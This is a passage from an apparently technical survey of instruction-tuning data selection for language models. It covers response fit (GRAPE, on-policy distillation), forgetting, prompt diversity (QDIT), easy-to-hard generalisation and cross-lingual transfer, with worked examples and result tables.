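Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, built a selection method, GRAPE, on the same idea. It has four steps:

1. For each prompt, collect several good responses from existing datasets or from different models.
2. Use the base model to calculate the probability of each response given the prompt.
3. Keep the most probable response and discard the others.
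4. Tune the base model on the chosen responses in the ordinary way.

Suppose the prompt asks for the first step of a tiramisu recipe and there are four candidates, each of them acceptable:

| Candidate | Token probabilities | Whole response | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat four eggs. | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/4 | 1/256 | 4.00 |
| Whisk four eggs. | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/128 | 3.36 |
| Whisk four eggs with sugar. | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/256 | 2.52 |
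| Take of eggs, four. | 1/16, 1/32, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 | 1/262,144 | 8.00 |

GRAPE would choose "Whisk four eggs." because its overall probability is highest. Selecting by perplexity, which averages over tokens, would favour the more informative "Whisk four eggs with sugar." GRAPE's rule as stated therefore tends to favour short answers.

Zhang and colleagues first tested GRAPE on about 80,800 coding, maths and logic prompts. They added roughly ten responses per prompt from six models and filtered them with answer checks. One comparison set contained only responses from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the strongest teacher. Another had three times as many responses, chosen at random from the pool. The scores are averages over nine tests.

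| Student | Original dataset | Strongest teacher | Three times the data | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE scored highest with every student model, and tripling the data never beat the original dataset. GRAPE's lead over the original dataset is less certain for Qwen, because two of Qwen's nine baseline scores are identical to Llama-3.2-3B's and may be a copying error. GRAPE also took responses from several teacher models, so its data may have been more varied than the strongest teacher's responses.

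A smaller experiment avoids that problem. The team drew ten responses per prompt from a single teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and trained Mistral-7B on the best-fitting ones. Mistral-7B then had a length-corrected win rate of 28.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.8% after training on an existing set of responses by the same teacher.

The team also tested data that developers actually use, taken from Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, two openly published training recipes that share many prompts. They found 350,400 prompts with at least two different responses, and 1.03 million responses in all. The table gives averages over six scores for chat, reasoning, knowledge, maths and coding.

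| Training responses | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable (GRAPE) | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| Random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Least probable | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| All 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |
| Full Tulu 3 set (939,000) | 32.4 | 29.9 | 42.7 |

The paper labels the third row "Highest", but this seems to be a mistake, because its description of the baselines matches the least probable responses. The 32.4 for Llama is the score of the published Tulu 3 model, which trained on almost three times as many examples and went through them twice. About half of GRAPE's lead over that model comes from LeetCode programming problems (19.4 against 7.8), and the Tulu 3 model did slightly better on the knowledge test MMLU.

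Training on the most probable, random and least probable responses gave different results even though the prompts and the number of examples were the same, which is good evidence that the choice of response matters. It is weaker evidence that closeness to the model's own writing alone explains the differences, because Zhang and colleagues didn't check the answers in this experiment, and responses to which a capable base model assigns high probability may also be more likely to be correct.

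### Solutions that score higher but teach less

*The Quality-Utility Paradox* tests the quality of training data against its closeness to the model's own writing. In it, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, try each of 100,000 problems eight times. It solved about 34,000, and they kept one correct solution to each. They then assembled three other sets of solutions to the same problems. One came from NuminaMath, the source of the problems. GPT-5.2 produced the other two, one by correcting and tidying the small model's solutions with as few changes as possible, and the other by solving the problems from scratch.

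They trained the student in two ways, by ordinary supervised tuning and by dynamic fine-tuning, a method from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025). This method multiplies each token's part of the objective by the probability $p$ that the model currently gives the token:

$$L_{\text{token}} = -\,\text{sg}(p)\,\log p$$

The symbol sg means that training treats the multiplier as a fixed number. The reasoning is that a model writing on its own would produce the token with probability $p$, but ordinary tuning always trains on it, and so acts like reinforcement learning with a reward of $1/p$. Multiplying by $p$ cancels the $1/p$ and changes the push on the token from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$. For "Take", with a probability of 1/16, the push falls from 0.94 to 0.06, while for "Beat", with a probability of 1/2, it falls only from 0.5 to 0.25. *GFT* (2026) gives a similar explanation but applies the correction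 only to tokens below a chosen probability.

In the table, reward is the average score from a 72-billion-parameter model that grades maths solutions, and accuracy is an average over five maths tests. The last two rows come from a later experiment, in which a stronger model corrected the student's solutions but kept the student's style.

| Solutions | Reward | Perplexity | Accuracy, reweighted training | Accuracy, ordinary training |
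|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, from scratch | 1.88 | 2.69 | 30.02 | 23.26 |
| NuminaMath | 1.78 | 1.89 | 31.28 | 16.72 |
| Student's, refined by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 34.06 | 19.60 |
| Student's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 37.06 | 22.74 |
| Style kept, GPT-5.2 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 38.21 | – |
| Style kept, Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 1.37 | 1.46 | 39.12 | – |

Among the first four sets, the accuracy ranking after reweighted training was the exact reverse of the reward ranking. The student's own solutions got the lowest reward but led to the highest accuracy, 37.06 compared with 30.02 for the solutions GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch. Under ordinary training, the student's own solutions led to an accuracy of 22.74, slightly below the 23.26 from GPT-5.2's solutions.

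The reweighting could explain part of the paradox. It gives improbable tokens almost no weight, so it discards most of what is unfamiliar in GPT-5.2's solutions, whether style or substance. Three other students also did best with their own solutions under reweighted training. Under ordinary training, the students' own solutions beat GPT-5.2's for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (31.46 against 29.16) and Llama-3.2-3B (4.92 against 2.38), but not for DeepSeek-Math-7B (7.50 against 10.54). So a student's own solutions are only sometimes better than a stronger model's when developers train in the usual way. The refined solutions were more consistently worse than the originals, trailing them under both kinds of training for both Qwen students. For the smaller Qwen student, though, a lower learning rate could shrink the gap under reweighted training to 0.2 points.

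On a problem about two friends' ages, the student set up a wrong equation, tried the ages 13, 14, 15 and 16 in turn, and reached the right answer, 25, by luck. When GPT-5.2 refined the solution, it corrected the equation but also replaced the trials with a one-line argument about divisibility by 5. Elsewhere it merged numbered steps into dense paragraphs and removed the spaces around mathematical symbols. The student therefore had to learn a new way of writing along with the correction.

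The style-keeping experiment separated the two, and training on each version led to higher accuracy than training on the student's own solutions. This is the paper's best evidence that corrections help when they are written in language familiar to the student. It also shows that high reward isn't harmful in itself, because GPT-5.2's style-keeping solutions had a higher reward than its ordinary refinements and improved the student more.

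Perplexity doesn't fully account for this result. It fell only from 1.85 to 1.78 between GPT-5.2's two versions, while accuracy rose by four points. Some of the style-keeping solutions included stock phrases such as "Key elements", and the student gave the first word a probability of about three in a million. Such phrases raise the average perplexity but hardly affect reweighted training, so the rest of the text may have fitted the student better than the average indicates.

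Reward scores are also a doubtful measure of quality. All three reward models that Qian and colleagues tried ranked the student's own solutions last or second to last among the six sets, but one ranked GPT-5.2's from-scratch solutions third and another ranked them fifth. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger teacher can give better results, as it did for the OpenMathInstruct-2 dataset, and suggest that the dataset's uniform format had already removed most differences in style.

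### Making data that fits

GRAPE needs a supply of existing responses. A developer without one can use rejection sampling, which means generating responses with the student itself and keeping the correct ones. These responses fit the student well because filtering preserves the ratio between its correct methods. If the student solves a problem by one method 30% of the time and by another 10% of the time, and fails otherwise, three-quarters of the correct solutions will use the first method. Rejection sampling requires that the answers be checkable and that the student sometimes succeed, which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did on only about a third of its 100,000 problems. It can also be slow. Wu and colleagues needed at least two days of GPU time to generate and filter solutions for MATH, compared with half an hour for rewriting and seven minutes for finding the improbable tokens.

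Rewriting can be done without an automatic check because the model only has to put a reference answer in its own words. But the model can introduce mistakes as it rewrites. Wu and colleagues removed rewritten solutions with wrong final answers but did not check the steps. Training on the rewritten solutions preserved other abilities much better than training on the human solutions did, but had mixed effects on the task itself. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MATH score rose, while the score of Gemma-2-2B, a smaller Google model, fell by 28.8%, compared with 22.8% after training on the human solutions.

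On-policy distillation goes further by using the student's attempts even when they fail. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in its current state. As *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the method, the student writes a response, and at every position the teacher reads what the student has written so far and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. One version, set out in *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026), gives each token the student wrote a score:

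$$s_t = \log p_T(r_t \mid q, r_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(r_t \mid q, r_{<t})$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's probability, $p_\theta$ is the student's, and $r_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$. Suppose the student has described assembling the tiramisu and next writes "bake". The student gave that word a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives it 0.01. The score is −3.9, so the student becomes less likely to write "bake" there. If the student had written "chill", with a probability of 0.2 under the student and 0.8 under the teacher, the score would have been +1.4. Words to which the two models give similar probabilities score close to zero.

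Training therefore mainly corrects the mistake, and the student keeps its own way of writing wherever the teacher assigns it equal probability. Reinforcement learning with one reward per response is less precise. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that such a reward shows which attempts were better but not which tokens made them better.

On-policy distillation is weaker when the student goes badly wrong, because the teacher then has to score continuations of text it would never have written. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how this makes the teacher's scores unreliable, and proposes sampling from a blend of student and teacher instead. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) adds complete teacher responses to the training. Among several correct responses, it chooses the one nearest to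 the student, much as GRAPE would.

### Does better fit prevent forgetting?

When a model trains on a new task, it often loses some of its earlier abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much supervised tuning and reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct forget. They trained dozens of versions on maths, science questions or using software tools, then retested them on unrelated benchmarks. At equal accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the supervised ones lost much more.

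They looked for a measurement that would predict the loss and settled on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model $p_0$ and the trained model $p_\theta$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_r p_0(r \mid q)\,\log\frac{p_0(r \mid q)}{p_\theta(r \mid q)}$$

The divergence between the original and trained models is zero if they give every response the same probability, and large if the trained model rarely writes what the original often wrote. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-recognition experiment it explained 96%, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%.

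The image experiment also tested whether the training method or the data was responsible for the forgetting. A network that could recognise both digits and clothing was trained further to decide whether a digit was even or odd, with any even digit counting as a correct label for a picture of a 4. Supervised training on arbitrary correct labels made the network forget a lot about clothing. Reinforcement learning made it forget less, and supervised training on the correct labels closest to its existing predictions made it forget least. So supervised tuning need not cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if its data requires no more change than the task does.

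The same paper connects this to rejection sampling by proving that, among all output distributions that are always correct, the student's own answers, filtered for correctness, are the closest to the original student. In the example with two methods, the divergence from the student is 0.92 for the filtered mixture and 2.30 for a teacher's solutions that all use the student's rarer method. The proof uses the reverse direction of the divergence, $\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0)$, which predicted forgetting almost as well in the image experiment.

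Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that sampling from the student once, filtering the results and training on them is not enough to avoid much forgetting. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised tuning on correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Below, gain is the improvement on the new task and loss is the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points.

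| Student and task | Supervised gain | Supervised loss | Reinforcement learning gain | Reinforcement learning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

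Both students were already instruction-tuned. When Chen and colleagues replaced the larger model's answers with filtered answers the student had written before training, the student still forgot severely. When the student instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and still matched the accuracy of ordinary supervised tuning. This is probably because the student changes during training, so answers that fitted it at the start fit less well later. *TMS* (2026) gives a similar explanation and reports that updating the training data as the model changes preserves much of what reinforcement learning preserves, without rewards.

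These findings seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, whose model forgot nothing after training on solutions it had written beforehand. The training settings may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, and Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, although their models then fell short on the new task. Chen and colleagues also found that KL divergence did not always predict forgetting, so the rule from *RL's Razor* has not been shown to hold in general.

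On-policy distillation has the advantage of fresh attempts because it trains the student on answers the student has just written. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used one model as both student and teacher, but showed only the teacher copy a worked demonstration of the task. The student learned new tasks better than with supervised tuning and forgot substantially less. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two methods more closely on coding problems, using a teacher copy that saw feedback on earlier attempts. Supervised tuning on this teacher's successful answers led to lower coding scores and more forgetting than having the teacher score the student's own attempts. Both methods used the same teacher, so the difference came from how the student learned from it.

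More general training prompts do not reliably reduce forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) compares training on legal texts with training on the broad Tulu 3 data and finds no consistent difference in forgetting. For instance, models trained on the general data lost slightly more ability in maths and reasoning but kept to requested formats better.

### How much can a model learn from its own writing?

If the aim is to change a model, it seems odd to train it on what it would have written anyway. For unfiltered samples the objection is exactly right. Each sampled response pushes up its own probability at the expense of the others, and on average these pushes cancel out:

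$$\sum_r p_\theta(r \mid q)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid q) = \nabla_\theta \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid q) = 0$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction in which training would move the parameters. The probabilities always sum to 1, so nothing can increase their sum.

Filtering changes this, because training only on the student's correct solutions moves it from solving the example problem 40% of the time towards solving it every time. The student learns no new method, but it becomes more reliable with the methods it has. This can help a lot, as Yu and colleagues found when their students practised problems they could already solve. But if the student never solves a problem, the filter leaves no solutions to train on. Qian and colleagues used only problems that their student had solved at least once, so their comparison leaves out the problems where GPT-5.2's solutions could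 have helped the student most.

Relying too much on a model's own responses can narrow what it learns, even when those responses are useful. Zhang and colleagues tuned a model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on them. For Mistral-7B, this copy scored 28.4, compared with 32.7 for a copy trained on the original data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 29.4 and 36.8. They attribute the lower scores to a lack of variety in the solutions. Similarly, Schaffelder and Gatt found that after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was tuned on its own answers, it was worse at predicting human writing than a copy tuned on answers from several models, and its own writing became more predictable.

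The successful methods all add something the student didn't have. Rejection sampling adds a check on the sampled responses, GRAPE adds responses from other models, and on-policy distillation adds a teacher's judgement of each step. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) notes that distillation generally needs a teacher stronger than the student. A copy of the student can serve as the teacher if it sees a demonstration or feedback that the student does not.

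Knowledge that is new to the student is the hardest case. A name or date it has never seen will be improbable however familiar the rest of the sentence is, so a method that ignores improbable tokens will tend to skip the fact the example was meant to teach. Some of the methods that Li and colleagues review therefore also measure how the student's probability is spread over the alternatives. If it is spread over many possible years, the student probably lacks the right one. If the student gives "Beat" a much higher probability than "Take", the difference is probably style. But a student that has wrongly learned that tiramisu is baked will also give "bake" a much higher probability than "chill", and its probabilities alone can't distinguish this mistake from a preference in wording.

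## Which prompts the data must cover

Methods for improving model fit change only the responses, but even excellent responses can't make up for prompts that are too similar. Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand dessert recipes, all correct, complete and clear. Home cooks also ask how to sharpen a knife, what to use instead of eggs and whether yesterday's rice is safe to eat, and another dessert recipe would help very little with those questions. The model will probably still try to answer them, since training on a single task can be enough for that, but it has to rely on pretraining for what a good answer contains.

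If the training prompts are all alike in some respect, the model's inductive bias determines what it does with prompts that differ. For example, the training prompts might all be about one topic, all easy or all in English, or they might all ask for advice when the model will later have to act.

### How selecting for quality narrows the set

A quality filter usually scores each example on its own. The score of a good tiramisu recipe doesn't depend on how many similar recipes the set already has, so the filter keeps all the near-duplicates. Scores also differ by type of prompt. The ChatGPT filter used to build AlpaGasus removed a larger share of Alpaca's coding examples than of its examples overall.

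In *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted the main verb and first noun from each Alpaca instruction and compared selections of 3,000 examples. The examples with the highest quality scores were less varied than a random selection.

Their own method, Quality-Diversity Instruction Tuning (QDIT), also takes the variety of the whole selection into account. It turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. If $V$ is the pool of available prompts and $A$ the selected ones, the diversity of the selection is

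$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \text{sim}(a, v)$$

For each prompt in the pool, the formula finds the most similar selected prompt and adds up these similarities. The total is high if every prompt in the pool has a close match in the selection. QDIT starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the example with the highest combined score:

$$f(a \mid A) = (1-\alpha)\,[\,d(A \cup \{a\}) - d(A)\,] + \alpha\, q(a)$$

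Here $q(a)$ is the example's quality score, which comes from ChatGPT or from a model trained on human preferences, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of quality. When $\alpha$ is 1, only quality counts, as in AlpaGasus.

Suppose the pool has four prompts and QDIT has already selected "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". This prompt has a similarity of 0.9 to "How do I make tiramisu?", 0.8 to a request for a trifle recipe and 0.1 to a question about knives. Adding the knife question raises that question's highest similarity to any selected prompt from 0.1 to 1, a gain of 0.9. The other two candidates are already close to the selected prompt, so adding either one gains much less.

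| Candidate | Quality | Gain in diversity | Score, α = 0.7 | Score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make tiramisu? | 0.92 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Give me a recipe for trifle. | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| How do I sharpen a knife? | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

QDIT selects the knife question when α is 0.7, even though its answer is weaker, and a second tiramisu recipe when α is 1. The right value of α depends on the scales of the two scores, so a developer has to find it by experiment.

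Bukharin and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B on selections from five pools and compared each model with one tuned on all of Alpaca. In the table, a score of 1 means the two models won equally often, and a higher score means the model tuned on the selection won more often. For each model, the hardest prompts are the 10% on which an automatic scorer gave its answers the lowest grades.

| Selection | All prompts: random | Quality only | QDIT | Hardest 10%: random | Quality only | QDIT |
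|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat, 10,000 of 1.3 million | 1.138 | 1.224 | 1.226 | 1.074 | 1.175 | 1.280 |
| LMSYS-Chat, 10,000 of 1 million | 1.113 | 1.198 | 1.224 | 1.057 | 1.052 | 1.149 |
| Mixed, 10,000 of 270,000 | 0.899 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.940 | 0.989 | 0.973 |
| Alpaca, 3,000 of 52,000 | 0.929 | 0.920 | 1.026 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.924 |
| Databricks, 1,000 of 15,000 | 0.640 | 0.710 | 0.739 | 0.632 | 0.681 | 0.742 |

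QDIT beat quality-only selection on average for every pool, though the difference was negligible for UltraChat. Its advantage was usually larger on the hardest prompts, where quality-only selection twice did worse than random selection. By the automatic scorer's grades, QDIT's lead over quality-only selection was 1.5% on average and 5.2% on the worst tenth of answers. Values of α between 0.5 and 0.9 usually worked best, and performance fell clearly at 0.1, where variety comes at the expense of quality.

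One test prompt asked for help making a short video. The most similar prompt in the quality-only set was unrelated to videos, and the model trained on that set only repeated the user's requirements. The QDIT set included a request for a short video about nutrition, and the model trained on it made useful suggestions. QDIT's selections generally had closer matches to the test prompts, but Bukharin and colleagues caution that it is hard to attribute the gains directly to these closer matches.

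QDIT measures how well a selection represents the pool, not how well it covers the prompts an assistant needs to handle. For an assistant for home cooks, QDIT can't add questions about knives if the pool has none, and it will select tax law examples if a third of the pool is about tax law.

### How many different instructions a model needs

Real prompts differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to count the kinds in a dataset. In *ONLY-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) used an artificial task in which every instruction is a rule for replacing one string with another. The rule "iss → art", for example, turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". They trained small GPT-2-style networks on a million examples each, varied the number of rules, and tested the networks on unseen rules.

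Networks trained on fewer than about 300 rules always failed to apply new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples of each training rule, while networks trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded even with few examples of each. Within this budget, more examples per rule could not make up for too few rules. This is probably because a network can memorise a few hundred rules separately, but with many more, learning to read and apply a rule is easier. The lower threshold is approximate, since the paper elsewhere gives it as 500. About 400 rules were enough when some rules didn't match the string and the network had to leave the string unchanged in those cases.

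With 10,000 rules or more, networks performed well even when a few rules had most of the examples. With only 1,000 rules, a very uneven spread of examples sharply reduced accuracy, because too few rules had a meaningful number of them.

The rules also had to differ enough from each other. Networks trained on 500 or fewer rules, all for highly repetitive strings such as "aaabbbccc", never learned to handle less repetitive strings. Combining several kinds of pattern helped, but only with many rules.

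These thresholds don't carry over to pretrained language models, because the small networks were trained only on string replacements, while a base model's pretraining data already includes many instructions. But when Zhang, Wang and Charton trained Mistral-7B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 algebra examples, it also applied unfamiliar rules more accurately if the examples covered more rules.

They also tried replacing part of a coding dataset with general requests from Alpaca. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B averaged 64.2% on coding tests after training on 20,000 coding examples, and 67.1% when 2,000 of those were replaced with Alpaca examples. This was also higher than the 66.4% from 75,000 coding examples. With 5,000 Alpaca examples, the average fell to 64.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from HumanEval, one of the two families of tests, so the best proportion is uncertain.

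A similar experiment with Mistral-7B started from maths and coding data. Replacing half of 20,000 such examples with more general ones raised the overall average from 39.1 to 44.9, while 80,000 maths and coding examples reached only 41.7. But most of the improvement was in following explicit instructions, and on the other tests the 80,000 maths and coding examples did better than the 20,000 mixed ones (51.6 against 49.0).

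### When another kind of prompt does harm

Adding a new kind of prompt can also make a model worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2 models on every combination of three datasets: Alpaca, a coding dataset and P3, a collection of standard language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions. They took 20,000 examples from each. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

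| Training data | Chat skills (of 100) | Language-processing tests (%) | Coding problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.6 | 13.7 |
| Alpaca | 60.6 | 56.9 | 13.5 |
| Coding | 57.4 | 56.2 | 16.2 |
| P3 | 45.8 | 58.2 | 4.6 |
| Alpaca and coding | 61.2 | 56.1 | 17.5 |
| Alpaca and P3 | 58.2 | 56.9 | 13.8 |
| All three | 59.6 | 57.1 | 16.0 |

Adding coding examples to Alpaca slightly improved the model's chat skills, but adding P3 made them worse, even though the training set became larger and more varied. The answers in P3 are in a form that suits tests better than conversation, and P3 helped most on tests that resembled its examples. A developer who wants a chatbot should therefore add prompts that resemble what users will ask, and can't assume that every new kind of prompt will help.

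### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Of all the gaps in a dataset's coverage, a developer would most like to leave a lack of hard problems unfilled, because these are expensive to write and experts often get them wrong. If training on easy problems also improved a model's answers to hard ones, easy examples, which are cheaper and more reliable, could replace many of the hard ones.

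Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this with science questions, trivia and school maths problems. They defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of steps in the solution. They then measured what share of the benefit of hard examples a model could get from easy ones:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{E - U}{H - U}$$

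The three terms are a model's accuracy on hard test questions after easy examples ($E$), after hard examples ($H$), and without examples ($U$). If a model scores 40% without examples, 50% with hard ones and 48% with easy ones, easy data recovers 80% of the gap.

For Llama-2-70B, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100%. In the main experiments, however, the researchers only put eight or ten examples in the prompt and didn't train the model. They also trained small sets of added parameters on 160 examples. This gave similar results except on school maths, where easy data did worse. The small number of examples supports their interpretation that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has.

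Easy data could even be the better choice. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one and compared training sets of equal cost, using a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. More often than not, the easy set led to higher accuracy on hard questions. Easy data also gave better results on high-school and college science questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

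The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They defined difficulty by what language models get wrong, using results from more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. Their statistical model, which comes from educational testing, gives each language model $j$ a skill $s_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$:

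$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_j - b_i)}}$$

Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained instruction-tuned models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. On their difficulty scale, a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its skill equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its skill is one point higher.

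The gains were mostly limited to groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct improved on other easy questions after training on the easiest group, but the benefit quickly faded in the harder half. When the difficulty gap was large enough, training could lower scores, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. On the reasoning benchmark BBH, for example, training on the hardest questions lowered scores on easy ones.

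The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Hase and colleagues compared easy data with hard data, while Kordi and colleagues compared training with no training. If hard data raised a score by one point and easy data raised it by 0.8, easy data would achieve 80% of the gain from hard data but would barely improve on no training. Kordi and colleagues also started from models that were already instruction-tuned, and some of their training groups were small (117 questions for the science benchmark ARC), so there may have been little to gain.

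The definitions of difficulty also differ. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures were mostly poor predictors of which questions are hard for models, so questions that are easy for people can include many that are hard for models. The "easy" examples in the study by Hase and colleagues may therefore have varied widely in difficulty for the model. The human measure is the relevant one for a developer's budget, because people's time costs money. But using only problems that are already easy for models would be risky.

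Language models are particularly weak at long calculations. In an experiment by Puduppully and colleagues, accuracy fell once problems needed more steps than any in the training data.

### Training in one language and testing in others

Most instruction-tuning data is in English, and writing equally good examples in every language would multiply the cost. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, tuned Llama-2-13B on the 15,000 English examples from Databricks and tested it in French, Portuguese and Russian. Human judges rated its helpfulness at 1.35 out of 2 in these languages, compared with 1.77 in English. The model nearly always answered in the right language, but it scored 1.46 for factuality, compared with 1.80 in English. Adding translated examples did not improve factuality.

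A model tuned on LIMA's thousand examples scored 1.60 for helpfulness in English but only 0.94 in the other languages. The model often replied in the wrong language or wrote incoherent text. LIMA's examples are carefully chosen, but the model still overfit to English. The Databricks set is larger than LIMA and has different content, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference mattered. The judges also read answers to only 30 prompts per language.

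A few examples in other languages can greatly improve a model's answers in those languages. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 4,640 examples from LIMA and OpenAssistant, translated into 11 languages. Replacing 40 of the English examples with examples spread over those languages substantially improved the model's answers in them. In a second experiment, adding only five languages also improved answers in six languages missing from the tuning data. With three or four tuning languages, the model did almost as well in an unseen language as a model tuned entirely in that language, and further languages hardly helped.

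PaLM 2 had learned from text in hundreds of languages, which may be why so few examples were enough. Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, tested models pretrained mainly on English. They tuned Llama-2-7B on 3,200 conversations, replacing 200 English ones with conversations in each new language. Helpfulness in other common languages rose sharply when they added a second language and levelled off with the third. Translations of the English conversations worked as well as conversations originally written in the new languages, so the gain came from the languages and not from new kinds of request.

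Kew and colleagues concluded that the tuning data needs a second language, whereas Chirkova and Nikoulina got good results with English alone. Chirkova and Nikoulina tried several learning rates and found that a poor choice could make the model answer in the wrong language, so different training settings may explain the disagreement. Kew and colleagues gave the lowest score to any answer in the wrong language, so part of the gain they measured came from answering in the right one.

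Transfer failed for Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which are rare in Llama 2's pretraining data. The model's answers looked like the right language but were mostly nonsense, and tuning on more languages didn't fix this. Tuning on more languages also had little effect on multiple-choice test results in any language.

More recent work has tested whether reasoning transfers. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems with reinforcement learning and tested it in eleven languages:

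| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 in English | 54.24% |
| 2,000 in English | 55.82% |
| 1,000 in English and the same 1,000 in Russian | 57.87% |
| 3,000 in English | 57.13% |
| 1,000 in English and the same 1,000 in Russian and French | 58.38% |

Repeating the English problems in Russian helped more than adding a thousand new English problems. It also helped more than adding different problems in Russian, which suggests that seeing the same problem in two languages is itself useful. Little of the gain came from answering in the right language, since the model trained only on English problems already did that more than 99% of the time. Accuracy in the less widely used languages rose from 29.53% to 36.27%.

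These results may be too optimistic for instruction tuning. When Yang and colleagues compared published reasoning models, those trained by supervised tuning often gained little or got worse in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, while those trained by reinforcement learning usually improved. The models differed in other ways, but *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) also reports that supervised tuning transfers less well between languages than reinforcement learning does. After training on German data, its reinforcement-learning model scored 30.8 for generalisation on a multilingual knowledge test, and its supervised model scored 8.0. This would fit Morris and colleagues' point that supervised tuning also teaches incidental features of a worked answer, since the language of the answer is one such feature.

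English is not always the best training language. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in eleven languages, one at a time. Much of the improvement carried over to the other languages, and for two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali improved performance in Chinese more than training in any other language did. Transfer to Swahili and Telugu was weaker, and examples in those languages brought larger gains.

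## What training data for one situation teaches about conduct in another

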